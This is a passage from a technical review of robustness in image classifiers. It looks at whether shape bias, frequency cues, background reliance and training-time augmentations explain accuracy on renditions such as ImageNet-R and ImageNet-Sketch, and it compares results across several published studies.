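If shortcuts matter across many classes, models that depend on them less should do better on renditions overall. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this with 48 networks in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They measured each network's shape bias on cue-conflict images, along with other traits that separate networks from people, and compared these with its accuracy on several test sets.

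All 48 models were unmodified ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, but they were trained in different ways. Fifteen came from a series of adversarial training runs of increasing strength, starting at zero. The others included networks trained with altered photographs, stylised images or newer training recipes, and networks that learned without labels before a final step that used them.

Keeping the architecture the same matters because architectures differ in both shape bias and accuracy. If transformers had a higher shape bias than convolutional networks and also did better on renditions, shape bias would correlate with accuracy on renditions even if it had no effect on that accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations reported in earlier work disappeared when they compared only ResNet-50s.

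This effect can be large enough to reverse a correlation. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) examined 624 ImageNet models of many designs and found a correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy. Among the 48 ResNet-50s, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary photographs was −0.76. The two studies used different kinds of correlation and different sets of photographs, but those differences can't explain a reversal of this size. Restricting the study to ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet also rules out that some models did better because their extra training data included drawings.

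Gavrikov and Keuper measured the relations with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two measures rank the models. It is 1 when the rankings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when there is no overall tendency. The researchers averaged results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet into one score, which they call "concepts". Shape bias had no significant correlation with this score across all 48 models, but had a moderate correlation of 0.41 when the adversarially trained networks were excluded.

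This average is a poor guide to renditions made by people. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet ranged from 30% to 91%, while accuracy on ImageNet-R ranged only from 30% to 47%, so Stylized-ImageNet has the most influence on the ranking. The two networks above 90% had trained on images of exactly that kind. The supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists every model's scores, from which one can calculate separate correlations with shape bias:

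| Comparison | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 models | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Without the 15 adversarially trained models | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All 48 models, allowing for ImageNet accuracy | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Without the 15, allowing for ImageNet accuracy | 0.75 | 0.66 |

With 48 models, a correlation has to be about 0.29 or stronger in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the four simple correlations is strong enough, so knowing a ResNet-50's shape bias is almost no help in predicting how many renditions it will get right. A few of the networks show why:

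| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| DINO, which learns without labels | 18% | 75.3% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| A newer recipe, "B1K" | 19% | 79.2% | 43.0% | 31.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

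The DINO and B1K networks have nearly the same shape bias, but B1K is 13 points better on ImageNet-R. The strongest adversarial training more than triples the standard network's shape bias but lowers its accuracy on both rendition sets.

### Allowing for accuracy on photographs

The lower two rows show a much stronger relation. They are partial correlations, which estimate how shape bias relates to performance on renditions among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Models with a higher shape bias do much better, whether or not the adversarially trained models are included.

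The simple correlations are close to zero because two tendencies offset each other. Networks with a higher shape bias are usually worse at photographs, and networks that are worse at photographs are usually worse at renditions too. ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on ImageNet-R and 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The network trained only on stylised images, for example, is 16 points below the standard network on ImageNet but 4 points above it on ImageNet-R.

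*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) suggests one reason why shape bias and ImageNet accuracy conflict. As networks became more shape-biased, they lost more accuracy at naming a dog's breed than at recognising that the animal was a dog. The same loss would presumably affect some of the 31 dog breeds in ImageNet-R, at least where the artist depicted the coat.

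Like effective robustness, the partial correlation measures something narrower than the simple correlation does. It is more relevant to shortcuts, though it doesn't help identify the network with the highest accuracy on drawings. It suggests that networks lose less accuracy when the medium changes if they more often classify by shape.

The link between shape bias and accuracy on renditions is still only a correlation. Training on altered images can raise shape bias and, separately, make a network more robust to unfamiliar colours and surfaces. Three related networks in the supplement, trained with variants of one augmentation meant to promote shape, texture or a balance of both, show how hard it is to separate these effects. The shape version scored 40.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.8% for the texture version. But the balanced version scored 40.8%, despite a slightly lower shape bias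 than the shape version (26% against 28%).

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, found a similar trend using only 100 ImageNet classes. They trained 39 ResNet-50s, each on photographs altered in a different way. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on a group of five style tests, including sketches and silhouettes, but worse on noise and blur. They concluded that raising shape bias does not in itself make a network more robust.

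However, their style tests exaggerate the relation because one of the five is the cue-conflict set. The benchmark counts the shape as the correct answer on those images, and the researchers used the same answers to calculate shape bias. A network that names the shape more often therefore tends to score higher on both measures, even if it is no better at sketches.

### High frequencies help too

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well each network recognised photographs when only low or only high frequencies remained. They set the cutoff at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum, divided the accuracy on each filtered version by the accuracy on the originals, and averaged the four results. People recognise images easily from low frequencies, but an image without its lowest 30% of frequencies looks almost blank to them.

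Networks that did well on the high-frequency images also tended to do well on renditions, with a correlation of 0.53 between high-frequency performance and the "concepts" average. This suggests that relying on cues people can't see isn't always harmful. Low-frequency performance had a correlation of 0.30 with ImageNet-R, barely beyond what chance would produce, and −0.04 with ImageNet-Sketch.

DeepAugment with AugMix, the best of the 48 networks on both rendition sets, was also among the best at recognising high-frequency images. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that frequency shortcuts might explain part of the benefit of high frequencies, but they note that the correlation appears on many quite different test sets, which are unlikely to share the same shortcuts. High frequencies carry fine outlines as well as fine texture, so these networks might instead be using the thin edges that photographs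 and drawings share.

### Why the class and model results can both be right

The class-level study found a disadvantage for shortcut classes on ImageNet-R, while the model-level study found no simple relation between shape bias and the overall score. These results are compatible, partly because a problem that affects a few classes has little effect on an average. If strong shortcuts lowered accuracy by 10 points in a tenth of ImageNet-R's classes, the overall score would fall by one point, whereas the 48 networks' scores differ by almost 17 points, mostly for other reasons.

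The two studies also measure different things. Shape bias is a network's overall preference for shape over texture, whereas a frequency shortcut is specific to one class in one model. A network could have a high shape bias and still recognise window screens by their mesh.

Training can raise a model's shape bias while creating new shortcuts. In the 2023 study, adding stylised images to ResNet-18's training data removed its shortcuts for zebras and container ships but gave it one for Siamese cats. Counting shortcuts would therefore be a better way to compare models than measuring shape bias, provided the count included false positives.

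A causal test would have to remove the shortcut and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* for tasks such as identifying fabrics and diseased tissue, in which networks relied too heavily on a few low frequencies. They deleted those frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. On these tasks, accuracy on familiar kinds of image rose by up to 10%, compared with only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals.

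Researchers could apply the same design to renditions by deleting a class's shortcut frequencies from the training photographs, retraining the network, and checking whether it recognised more renditions of that class. An improvement would be much stronger evidence than either kind of correlation, because the renditions would be equally difficult before and after retraining.

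## Do rendition test sets reveal reliance on backgrounds?

Rendition test sets alone don't reveal reliance on backgrounds, because a rendition usually changes the object and its surroundings together. Classifiers do lose accuracy when only the background changes, which shows that they use it, but they usually lose far more on renditions. Changing backgrounds during training has raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by two to six points, although part of that gain may have other causes.

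A sketch of a shark on blank paper shows neither a shark's skin nor the sea, so a network that misclassifies it may have relied on either or both. A plush shark on a table lacks them too, but the table may also lead the network to predict another object.

### Swapping the backgrounds of photographs

The most direct test keeps the photographed object and changes what surrounds it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this for nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and fish. Software cut out each object, and the researchers pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a randomly chosen class. Their main measure was:

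background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so any damage from the editing should mostly cancel out when they are compared. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random backgrounds. Its background gap, the difference between the last two figures, was therefore 6 points. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have given a loss of about 20 points, but about 14 of those points were also lost when the new background came from the right class.

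The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine groups. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less.

Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, ran the same test on another ResNet-50 and also reported its accuracy on plain black backgrounds. It scored 86.8% on black backgrounds, 86.2% on same-class backgrounds and 78.9% on random ones. Removing the background did no more harm than replacing it with one from the same class, but accuracy was more than 7 points lower with random backgrounds than with either.

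The blank backgrounds of sketches may therefore explain little of the drop in accuracy on them, at least for classes this broad. The steep drop that Singer and colleagues found on line drawings also suggests this, since their photographs had no backgrounds either.

Backgrounds affect accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto flat grey and onto eight kinds of background. For a group of 20 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on airplanes was 4 points lower on clouds than on grey, but 51 points lower on buildings. Accuracy on dogs fell by no more than about 2 points on any background.

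Li then searched for the assignment of backgrounds to objects that lowered these classifiers' accuracy most, and tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. Those classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. Without airplanes, trucks, buildings and sea, the loss shrank to about 3 points. Classifiers could rely on scenery for a few of ImageNet-R's 200 classes as strongly as they did for airplanes, and a single score for all the classes might not show it.

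### Animals in common and uncommon surroundings

Pasted pictures look artificial, so *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used real photographs. Its test set, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 pictures of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations. The researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the pictures. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, if the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. For example, the model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass.

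People often describe the two groups as common and uncommon surroundings, but one model's accuracy decided which was which. That model's own drop of 30 points is partly a product of this selection, so the other models are more informative:

| Model | Common surroundings | Uncommon surroundings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, same training data | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
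| CLIP ViT-H/14, heavily filtered web data | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network trained on ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these background cues. But the advantage is small when the models are about equally accurate in common surroundings. ResNet-50 lost 2 points less than the second CLIP model, and ConvNeXt-B lost about 1 point less than the third. Choosing the groups with a CLIP model may also have put other CLIP models at a disadvantage.

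A larger problem is that the bears on grass are different bears in different photographs. They may be farther away, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) tested whether the difference in accuracy remained after the backgrounds were removed. On whole images, a CLIP model's accuracy was 83.5% in common surroundings and 68.0% in uncommon ones. On the animals alone, it was 81.6% and 68.4%, so about 85% of the difference remained. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also found that, for some CLIP models, isolating the object left the difference almost unchanged.

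The background carries some information, since the same CLIP model still scored 70% and 53% when given the surroundings without the animal. Some of that accuracy may come from the hole where the animal had been. In the nine-class test, Ryali and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 46% when a black hole kept the object's outline, but only 16% when repeated strips of scenery covered the whole area.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined CLIP's errors. They blocked the model's access to one region of the image at a time and measured how much its score for the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay outside the animal. By this measure, backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors in common surroundings and 7.3% in uncommon ones.

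The model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the first group and 46.6% in the second, so background-driven errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs, respectively. They would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. Confusion between similar animals was far more common. The method may miss some background effects, though, because snow could determine which of two similar animals the model chose even if the animal's face mattered more.

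### Backgrounds and newer models

Agarwal and her colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, and tested 18 CLIP-type models on the edited pictures. OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-B/16 labelled 52.2% of them correctly, and 15.6% of its errors were background-driven. The best version of SigLIP 2, a newer model, labelled 64.9% correctly, but 20.3% of its errors were background-driven. Multiplying each model's error rate by its background-driven share shows that both made such errors on about 7% of all pictures, so the newer model did not make noticeably fewer of them. The editing model may also have altered the objects, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the setting.

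*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) controls for the effect of changing the background at all. The study placed birds on different backgrounds and measured how much the model's lead for its original answer changed. In two CLIP models, switching to the other type of background, such as from land to water, changed the lead about 1.6 times as much as switching to a new background of the same type. In a SigLIP model the ratio was 1.4. These models do respond to the type of background, but a new background of the same type has well over half the effect of one of the other type.

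### Changing backgrounds during training

If reliance on backgrounds causes errors on renditions, training that reduces this reliance should raise accuracy on ImageNet-R. Ryali and colleagues tested this with MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. Like SimCLR, these methods train a network without labels to match differently altered copies of a photograph. Two crops of a shark photograph may both contain blue water, so the network could match them by the water and learn little about sharks.

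To prevent this, the researchers used software to find the main object and changed the background of some copies in one of three ways:

- Removal replaces the background with a uniform grey.
- Random replacement uses a background from another photograph.
- Swapping does the same, and also adds a different object on the same background as one of the copies. The network has to represent these two pictures differently, so matching by background counts against it. This works only with MoCo-v2, which contrasts each picture with others.

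They then froze each ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier on top of it with ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels. The table gives the results of the longest training runs.

| Method | Background change | ImageNet | Background gap | Shape bias | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | None | 71.0% | 10.0 | 28.8% | 30.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | Removal | 71.9% | 6.8 | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | Swapping | 72.2% | 4.4 | 33.4% | 33.5% |
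| BYOL | None | 73.8% | 9.1 | 27.6% | 34.4% |
| BYOL | Removal | 74.6% | 5.3 | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| BYOL | Random replacement | 74.8% | 4.4 | 31.0% | 39.2% |
| SwAV | None | 74.9% | 11.4 | 17.0% | 29.4% |
| SwAV | Removal | 76.1% | 9.3 | 17.7% | 32.7% |
| SwAV | Random replacement | 76.1% | 9.0 | 19.4% | 32.5% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 2.1 to 5.8 points across the long and shorter runs. Among the long runs, only the two altered versions of BYOL beat the supervised ResNet-50's 36.1%.

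The networks became less dependent on backgrounds. The background gap narrowed every time, and accuracy on Places-205, a scene recognition test, fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

Better object recognition in general can't explain most of the gain on renditions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by only about a point, and other improvements of that size on ImageNet came with much smaller gains on ImageNet-R, or none. For example, longer training without background changes raised SwAV's accuracy by 2.7 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on ImageNet-R. It raised BYOL's by 1.1 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 1.9 on ImageNet-R. The background changes also didn't make the networks more robust to everything, since BYOL lost 4 to 6 points on noisy photographs.

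But the gain doesn't closely match the reduction in background reliance either. With MoCo-v2, swapping narrowed the gap much more than removal, but accuracy on ImageNet-R was nearly the same. With BYOL, random replacement narrowed the gap more, but removal did better on renditions. The researchers repeated the shorter runs three times, and removal also beat random replacement in these by about a point on ImageNet-R, for both BYOL and SwAV.

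Removal may help with renditions because it accustoms a network to objects on plain backgrounds, which are common in drawings. It would then help even if the network had never relied on scenery. Ryali and colleagues suggest that the higher shape bias may also explain part of the gain. However, random replacement raised BYOL's shape bias more than removal did but helped it less on ImageNet-R.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to supervised classifiers. The same background changes raised a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.2 points, and its background gap was only about 7 points without them. The BYOL network still mislabelled about 60% of the renditions, even if all of its improvement came from relying less on backgrounds.

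### Crossing texture with background

To separate the causes, researchers could show a classifier the same object in four versions:

1. Cut the object out of its photograph and paste it back in the same place. This is the baseline, and it gives all four versions similar edges.
2. Repaint the object inside its outline with a texture that doesn't suggest any class, and keep the original background.
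3. Keep the original texture and paste the object onto an unrelated background.
4. Paste the repainted object onto the unrelated background.

Pasting an object back can itself change how many images a classifier gets right. Li used a similar check and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs.

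The following results are invented. They show how three networks with the same overall loss could differ:

| Network | Both original | Only background changed | Only texture changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 85% | 45% |
| C | 90% | 85% | 80% | 45% |

Network A depends mainly on texture and B mainly on the background. C can do without either cue as long as it has the other. To detect this, researchers would calculate how much worse the combined change is than the two separate changes added together:

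extra loss = loss from both − loss from texture − loss from background

For A and B this is 45 − 40 − 5 = 0 points, and for C it is 45 − 10 − 5 = 30 points. Changing one cue at a time would wrongly suggest that C hardly relies on either cue. Using a rendition set is most like comparing the first and last columns, between which all three networks lose 45 points.

The choice of background would affect the result, because the ResNet-50 in the nine-class test was much more accurate with a plain black background than with a random scene. Researchers should test both kinds, since renditions include drawings on blank paper as well as toys in furnished rooms. They also need to avoid any change so severe that it alone brings accuracy close to chance, because adding the second change could then lower accuracy only slightly.

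Cartoonists and toymakers also change an object's outline. Adding an altered outline as a third factor would make eight versions of each object. If a network did much worse on real drawings than on the version with all three changes, something else about drawings would have to explain the gap, such as their use of lines instead of shaded surfaces.

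## Which changes in training raise accuracy on renditions?

Distorting the colours and textures of ImageNet's photographs during training raises accuracy on renditions more than any other method that uses only those photographs. In 2020 the best combination of distortions raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%. Larger networks also do better, adding self-attention hardly helps, and adversarial training has mixed effects. The distortions help little when images differ in something other than colour and texture, such as the country where they were taken.

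### Distorting the training photographs

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images while keeping the original labels. Hendrycks and colleagues tested five kinds on ResNet-50:

- Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, usually near 1.
- Style transfer repaints photographs in the styles of artworks.
- AugMix puts a photograph through random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting it, reducing its number of colours or inverting its brightest areas.
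- DeepAugment passes a photograph through a deliberately damaged neural network.
- Adversarial training changes each pixel slightly, in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse.

DeepAugment was new. It works as follows:

1. Take two networks that turn one image into another. One compresses and reconstructs images, and the other increases their resolution.
2. Damage each network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs, and distort the signals passing between its layers in similar ways.
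3. Pass every ImageNet photograph through the damaged networks. The object usually remains recognisable, but its colours and textures change in unusual ways.
4. Train the classifier on the two distorted versions of ImageNet together with the originals.

Adversarial training adapts to the network as it learns. For a photograph x with label y, it looks for the worst small change δ and then adjusts the network's weights θ to cope with it:

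minimise over θ: the average of max loss(f(x + δ; θ), y), with each pixel's change at most 4/255 of the brightness range

The table gives top-1 error rates on ImageNet-R and on photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gain in accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 1.8 |
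| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 5.4 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 5.0 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 6.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | −4.7 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0% | 63.2% | 0.7 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 5.2 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on renditions by almost as much as the sum of their separate gains, so they probably help in different ways. Used alone, neither lowered accuracy on photographs, whereas style transfer lowered it by one point.

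DeepAugment doesn't need a trained network to produce its distortions. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried Noise2Net, a small network whose weights they redrew at random for every batch of images. It gave an error of 57.6% on renditions, slightly lower than with the two trained networks combined. Using all three reduced the error to 56.0%.

Adversarial training did badly here, but other versions of it have done well. Among models trained without extra data, Taori and colleagues found the highest ImageNet-R accuracy, 57.8%, in a network trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial images alongside ordinary ones. That was 7.5 points above what the network's accuracy on photographs predicts, a difference called effective robustness. The rest of its lead came from the underlying network, which was already very good at classifying photographs.

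### Larger networks and self-attention

A larger network of the same design makes fewer errors on renditions. ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, compared with 25.5 million in ResNet-50, and its error was 5.2 percentage points lower. In the related ResNeXt family, going from 25 million to 88 million weights reduced the error from 62.3% to 57.5%.

Augmentation also helps larger networks. Training the larger ResNeXt with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced its error by another 9.6 points, to 47.9%, nearly as large a reduction as in ResNet-50. This suggests that increasing network size does not overcome the problem that the distortions address.

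Larger networks are more accurate on photographs as well as renditions. Taori and colleagues found that design changes mostly improve accuracy under distribution shift by about as much as the gain on photographs predicts. Using a larger network is therefore a good way to raise accuracy on renditions, but the improvement is weak evidence that the network relies less on shortcuts.

Self-attention did not bring the same benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues added a form of it called squeeze-and-excitation to three larger networks. All three became 0.2 to 0.9 points more accurate on photographs and 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate on renditions. The differences are small enough that retraining might change some of them, but they give no reason to expect a gain on renditions.

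### Two methods tested on sketches

The researchers who introduced ImageNet-Sketch built it to test their own training method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop a network from classifying an image by its small details. They attached a second classifier to the network's first layer, where each position in the output describes only a small patch of the image. This side classifier tries to name the object from one patch at a time, and the main network learns to name the object while making the side classifier fail:

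main network's loss = loss on the whole image − λ × average loss of the side classifier over all patches

The number λ sets how strongly the method penalises local detail that helps identify the class. If the side classifier can recognise a dog from a patch of fur, the first layer has to change until the side classifier no longer can.

After five more rounds of training on ImageNet with this penalty, a trained AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. The new network correctly classified 1,617 drawings that the original had missed, but misclassified 1,098 that the original had got right.

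Some of the changes in labels fit the intended explanation. The original network labelled an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because of its fur, and a stethoscope as a hook, while the new one got both right. But the new network also made new errors, labelling three keyboards as crossword puzzles. These examples can't show how much of the one-point gain came from the penalty, because the comparison didn't include an AlexNet trained for five more rounds without it.

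Random convolutions produced a much larger gain. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, altered the training photographs as follows:

1. Choose a filter width k of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels at random.
2. Draw the filter's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the overall contrast about the same.
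3. Replace every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, across all three colour channels. A filter one pixel wide changes only the colours, while a wider one also scrambles details smaller than itself.
4. Leave about half of the images unaltered.
5. Make three versions of each photograph in this way, and penalise the network if its predictions for them differ.

Large shapes remain visible because the filter is the same across the whole image. Neighbouring areas that looked alike before filtering still look alike afterwards, so the boundary between a dark dog and a pale wall usually remains, although both may change colour.

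An AlexNet trained from scratch in this way scored 18.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10.3% for one trained without the filters. A variant that blended each filtered image with the original scored 16.9%. The blended variant had the higher shape bias (55% against 48%), so here too more shape bias did not mean higher accuracy on renditions.

Random convolutions raised accuracy by 7.8 points and the patch penalty by 1.0. The gap between the final scores is smaller, but those scores aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues started from an AlexNet that was already 1.8 points better. Xu and colleagues also ran both methods from the same starting network on PACS, the small set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on the sketches was 55.3% with neither method, 55.8% with the patch penalty and 68.5% with random convolutions, even without the penalty for inconsistent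 predictions.

### The dispute over artificial distortions

All these distortions are artificial, while people made the renditions in ImageNet-R for their own purposes. In 2020, two groups disagreed about whether training on artificial changes helps with naturally occurring ones.

Taori and colleagues call a distribution shift synthetic if someone created the test by modifying existing images, and natural if the test images are unmodified, as in ImageNet-R. They argue that methods that help with synthetic shifts usually don't help with natural ones. Among models with robustness methods or extra training data, effective robustness to noise, blur and similar damage correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

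Training a network on photographs with altered colour saturation helped it handle that change but barely helped on videos, where the test is whether the network still recognises an object a few frames later. The network lost only 1 point when the test images had altered saturation, compared with 12 points for an ordinary network. On videos, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

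Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of this argument. They pointed out that training on artificial distortions had raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, and they called this clear evidence against the view that such methods can't help with natural shifts. The distortions also helped on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, where training with DeepAugment and AugMix cut ResNet-50's error from 58.7% to 51.7%.

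Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their analysis. They confirmed the gain for the ResNet-50 and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the larger ResNeXt. Across all the models, robustness to image damage was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R, but the correlation rose to 0.76 among models that used robustness methods other than adversarial training. With methods such as augmentation, then, models that did well on damaged photographs also tended to do well on renditions.

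Hendrycks and colleagues showed that artificial distortions can help with a natural shift, while Taori and colleagues showed that they often don't. These results are compatible, since DeepAugment brought no such benefit on the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The benefit seems to depend more on whether the test changes colours, textures and fine detail, as renditions and blurry photographs do, than on whether a person or a program made the change.

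### Shop fronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves supplied some of the best evidence for this limit. They trained networks to recognise 20 types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from 200,000 Google Street View pictures. All the training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new type of camera. Each test set changed either the camera, the year or the country.

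| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, same conditions | Error, old camera | Error, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 55.4% |

Testing on shops in France doubled the error, and none of the methods reduced it much. Style transfer and DeepAugment, which had gained 5 to 6 points on ImageNet-R, raised the error slightly. French shops have different designs and architecture, and presumably signs in another language. Randomly changing the textures in a photo of a Canadian bakery does not teach a network what a French bakery looks like. Changing the camera or the year hardly affected the error, so the methods had little to improve in those tests.

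In a second test, the researchers trained networks on 48,000 pictures of clothing, all at a medium size, partly hidden and from the same type of viewpoint, then tested them with these conditions changed one at a time. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and suits pictures that contain several garments. The ordinary network scored 77.6 under the original conditions and averaged 55.1 under the changed ones. Style transfer raised these scores to 80.2 and 57.1, and AugMix raised them to 80.4 and 57.3. Both methods raised the average under changed conditions by about two points, which the improvement under the original conditions could explain.

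Augmentation helped more than average in one case, clothes that nobody was wearing. Style transfer raised the score there from 50.5 to 58.4, and AugMix raised it to 57.3. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that augmentation doesn't help with viewpoint.

These controls rule out the explanation that the distortions make a network better at handling change in general. The results are consistent with the distortions reducing reliance on texture, since neither test was designed to change texture. But they are also consistent with distorted photographs helping only because they look a bit like renditions.

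### Removing a shortcut or imitating the test

A network trained on altered photographs may do better on renditions because the two look similar, even if it still relies on the same kinds of cue. A photograph repainted in the style of an artwork resembles a painting, and ImageNet-R contains many paintings. AugMix can reduce the number of colours in a photograph, which gives it flat areas like those of a cartoon.

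The two explanations are hard to separate because removing a cue from photographs also makes them more like pictures that lack it. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on PACS sketches from 55.3% to 60.1% just by converting all the images to greyscale. The network could no longer use colour, but its training images also looked more like pencil drawings.

Comparing the gains on different styles is more informative. If an augmentation only imitates the test, it should help with the style it imitates and do little for the rest. Xu and colleagues trained AlexNets on ImageNet with different augmentations, then trained each further on three of the PACS styles, without augmentation, and tested it on the fourth. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

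| Augmentation on ImageNet | Photos | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 55.3% |
| Style transfer | 85.3% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Random convolutions | 84.5% | 62.6% | 66.1% | 69.2% |

Style transfer did about 3 points better than random convolutions on paintings but worse on sketches, as one would expect if part of its benefit came from training on painted textures. Imitating paintings can't explain the whole gain, though, because style transfer also raised accuracy by more than 10 points on black-and-white sketches, which look little like paintings. Random convolutions, which don't copy any artistic style, raised accuracy on sketches even more.

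The results for Noise2Net also suggest this, since a network with random weights has never processed a drawing or a painting. But it might produce flat or strangely coloured images that happen to resemble some renditions. Measuring ImageNet-R accuracy separately for each style would help settle the question. Plush toys and embroidery would be especially useful, because style transfer with paintings doesn't imitate them.

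Even if the distortions weaken a texture shortcut, the network may not switch to the cues people use, since training on stylised images hardly helped with Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. A network that relied on the outlines of parts instead would recognise many drawings but fail when an artist changes those parts.

### Repeating the training runs

Most of the results so far come from training each network once, but the same method can give a different result with a different random start. To examine how much this matters for methods that aim to reduce texture bias, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (*BiasBed*, 2023) trained ResNet-50s repeatedly with each method. They tested the networks on image sets including ImageNet-R and the line images from the original texture-bias study.

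Four of the methods alter the training images: two versions of DeepAugment, training on stylised images only, and "debiased" training. Debiased training gives one photograph the texture of another and trains the network to predict a mixture of both labels. The other three methods alter the network's internal responses. InfoDrop tends to switch off responses to plain or repetitive patches, while SagNet and pAdaIN mix the statistics of the responses between images, a kind of style transfer that doesn't create new images.

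The table gives the averages and the ranges over nine or ten runs per method.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Range on ImageNet-R | Range on line images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 22.5% | 21.8–22.8% | 17.9–28.9% |
| DeepAugment, compression network | 72.8% | 27.6% | 27.1–28.1% | 29.1–39.6% |
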